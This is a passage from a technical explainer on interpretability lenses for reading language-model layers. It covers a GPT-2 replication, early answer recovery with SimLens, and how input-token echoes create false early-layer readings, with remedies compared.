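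The developers trained probes to estimate how early such concepts could be read. For example, they trained a probe to distinguish ten athletes and recorded the first layer at which it was almost always right. The R-lens found the concepts closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it found them even earlier. The probes are only a rough guide because a probe can identify an athlete from the name even if the state doesn't contain the athlete's sport.

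### A small test on GPT-2

In a small replication with 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the rank was 220 for the Jacobian lens and 221 for the logit lens.

This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens because the test measures next-token prediction, which the lens isn't designed for. In Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison on Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three lenses at this task, and they regard that as an advantage. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens lost a second test too, on tokens up to five positions ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens includes effects on later positions, but a lens can identify the topic of a text without predicting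 its exact words.

The replication fitted its lens on only 30 sequences, though using 150 made little difference. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the fit had a larger effect, improving the average early-layer rank of the correct token from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens. Excluding early positions made almost no difference for Sonnet 4.5, so the effect can vary greatly between models.

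The replication also shows that a rank-based test can mislead. When it kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's entries, that lens appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version returned only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas. Common tokens are often fairly likely to come next, so a lens can achieve good ranks without reading the state. Anyone using such a test to choose a cutoff should also look at the tokens.

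### Answers that appear before the logit lens can read them

Skipping every layer before logit-lens readouts become sensible may discard layers that already contain the answer. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a linear probe recovers answer information much earlier than the logit lens does.

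The SimLens decoder stops normal processing at an intermediate layer and keeps only the states of the start-of-text marker and a candidate answer. It runs these through the remaining blocks and scores the candidate. On ARC, SimLens beat the baseline from layer 14 and matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the logit lens did not beat the baseline until layer 21. A study that started at layer 21 would miss seven layers at which SimLens could already recover answers.

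SimLens can overstate how far the model has got by layer 14, because all the later blocks still process the two states. Its success shows that these states contain enough information for the later blocks to reach the answer without the rest of the text, but the states may not encode the answer yet. The linear probe is better evidence of whether they do, because it does not use the later blocks.

The results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, suggest that the logit lens can also fail because of the answer's format. At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, SimLens gave the correct answer to 84.9% of the questions, while decoding the state directly gave 0%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half right, so the direct readouts were probably other tokens. The 0% score is therefore little evidence of whether the state favoured the right answer.

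### A false positive at the word "Paris"

Suppose researchers want to find the layer at which a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and record the first layer at which the logit lens returns "Paris" at any position. The readouts below are invented and are for a 12-block model with tied weights.

| Layer | Readout at "in" | Readout at "Paris" |
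|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | Paris |
| 3 | in | Paris |
| 6 | the | Paris |
| 9 | Paris | . |
| 12 | Paris | . |

The study records layer 0, before the model has done any processing, so that readout is only the embedding of the word "Paris" in the prompt. At the token "in", where it would be a real prediction, "Paris" first appears at layer 9.

Averaging over many prompts makes the error harder to notice. Suppose a 12-layer model recalls the answer at layer 9 for all 100 prompts in a study, but 30 of the prompts contain their own answer, so their measured layer is 0. The average is then 0.7 · 9 + 0.3 · 0 = 6.3, which wrongly suggests that the model recalls facts about halfway through the network instead of three quarters of the way through.

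The same error can create a false difference between models. A second model with separate input and output matrices might show no echo and give the correct average of 9. The researchers might then conclude that the first model recalls facts earlier, although the two differ only in how their embeddings decode.

Skipping a fixed number of layers may not remove every echo. If the study leaves out layers 0 to 4, the first "Paris" in the table is at layer 6 and is still an echo of the input token. The cutoff has to come after the echo ends at that position.

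### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies would prevent or reveal the error in the "Paris" example, at different costs:

| Remedy | First layer recorded for "Paris" | What it can lose or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start after the measured echo | 9 | Everything in the skipped layers, and echoes that last unusually long |
| Mask the current token | 9 | Genuine predictions of a repeated word, and variants of the current token |
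| Use layer 0 as a baseline | 9 | Echoes that first appear after layer 0 |
| Report every layer | 0, with the echo visible in the grid | Nothing, but the reader must recognise the echo |

To set a cutoff from the echo itself, researchers could run the model on ordinary text and calculate an echo rate for each layer:

echo rate = positions where the top token is the current token / all positions

Researchers would leave out positions where the model predicts a repeat, then start the analysis at the first layer after which the rate of input-token echoes stays below some limit, such as 1%. This adapts the cutoff to each model, unlike a fixed rule such as skipping layer 0. But an average can hide exceptions. At a rate of 1%, a scan of 10,000 positions would still contain about 100 echoes. In the Gemma-2-2B example, decoding at the position of "musical" returned that same token up to layer 20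 of 26, and a cutoff late enough to exclude this echo would leave only the last six layers.

Masking keeps all the layers. At each position, the researcher removes the current token from the ranking and reads the next-highest token. If the researcher is looking for one particular word, it is enough to ignore the positions where that word is the input, which is the simplest fix for the "Paris" example.

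Masking the input token at layer 0 leaves a readout that reflects vector similarity, not a prediction. In the toy vocabulary, the state (2, 0) gives "cat" 4 points, "mat" 2 and "sat" 0. With "cat" masked, the readout is "mat", only because its vector is more similar to the state than that of "sat". In a real model, masking "Paris" might produce a lower-case "paris" or "Parisian". Masking also hides correct predictions, such as the second "very" in "very very good".

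A layer-0 baseline shows how much of a readout was present before the first block. In the "Paris" example, the study would count a readout only if the same token did not already rank first at that position at layer 0. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, this baseline can miss an echo that masking would catch, because the current token may be absent at layer 0 and appear a few blocks later as if the model had inferred it.

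A baseline is also useful for measuring prediction. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top token is the correct next token in a 12-block model, using 204,800 tokens of text and including the embedding. These are some of its figures, with the layers renumbered so that the embedding is layer 0:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
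| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Without the layer 0 row, a reader might credit the first block with all of the tuned lens's 9.0% at layer 1, rather than the 5.5 points gained since layer 0. The logit lens's 0.7% at layer 0 is consistent with returning the current input token, but meaningless readouts would also score close to zero.

Reporting every layer avoids having to choose a cutoff. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, and it plots the forbidden word's probability after each of 28 blocks. The probability was close to zero through the first 22 blocks, whether or not the model went on to use the word, and the two cases separated only in the last six. Because the plot includes the early layers, readers can see for themselves that the probability did not differ between the cases there.

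Plotting every layer doesn't prevent errors in the statistics drawn from the plots. A search for the first layer at which a token appears is more likely to find a brief match when it covers more layers. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens returned the correct next token in at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but the final layer was right for only 39%, so at least 8% of tokens were decoded correctly at some layer and wrongly at the end. Lincroft and colleagues likewise warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Requiring a token to rank first for several consecutive layers would remove some brief matches, but not echoes of the input token, which can rank first for half the network.
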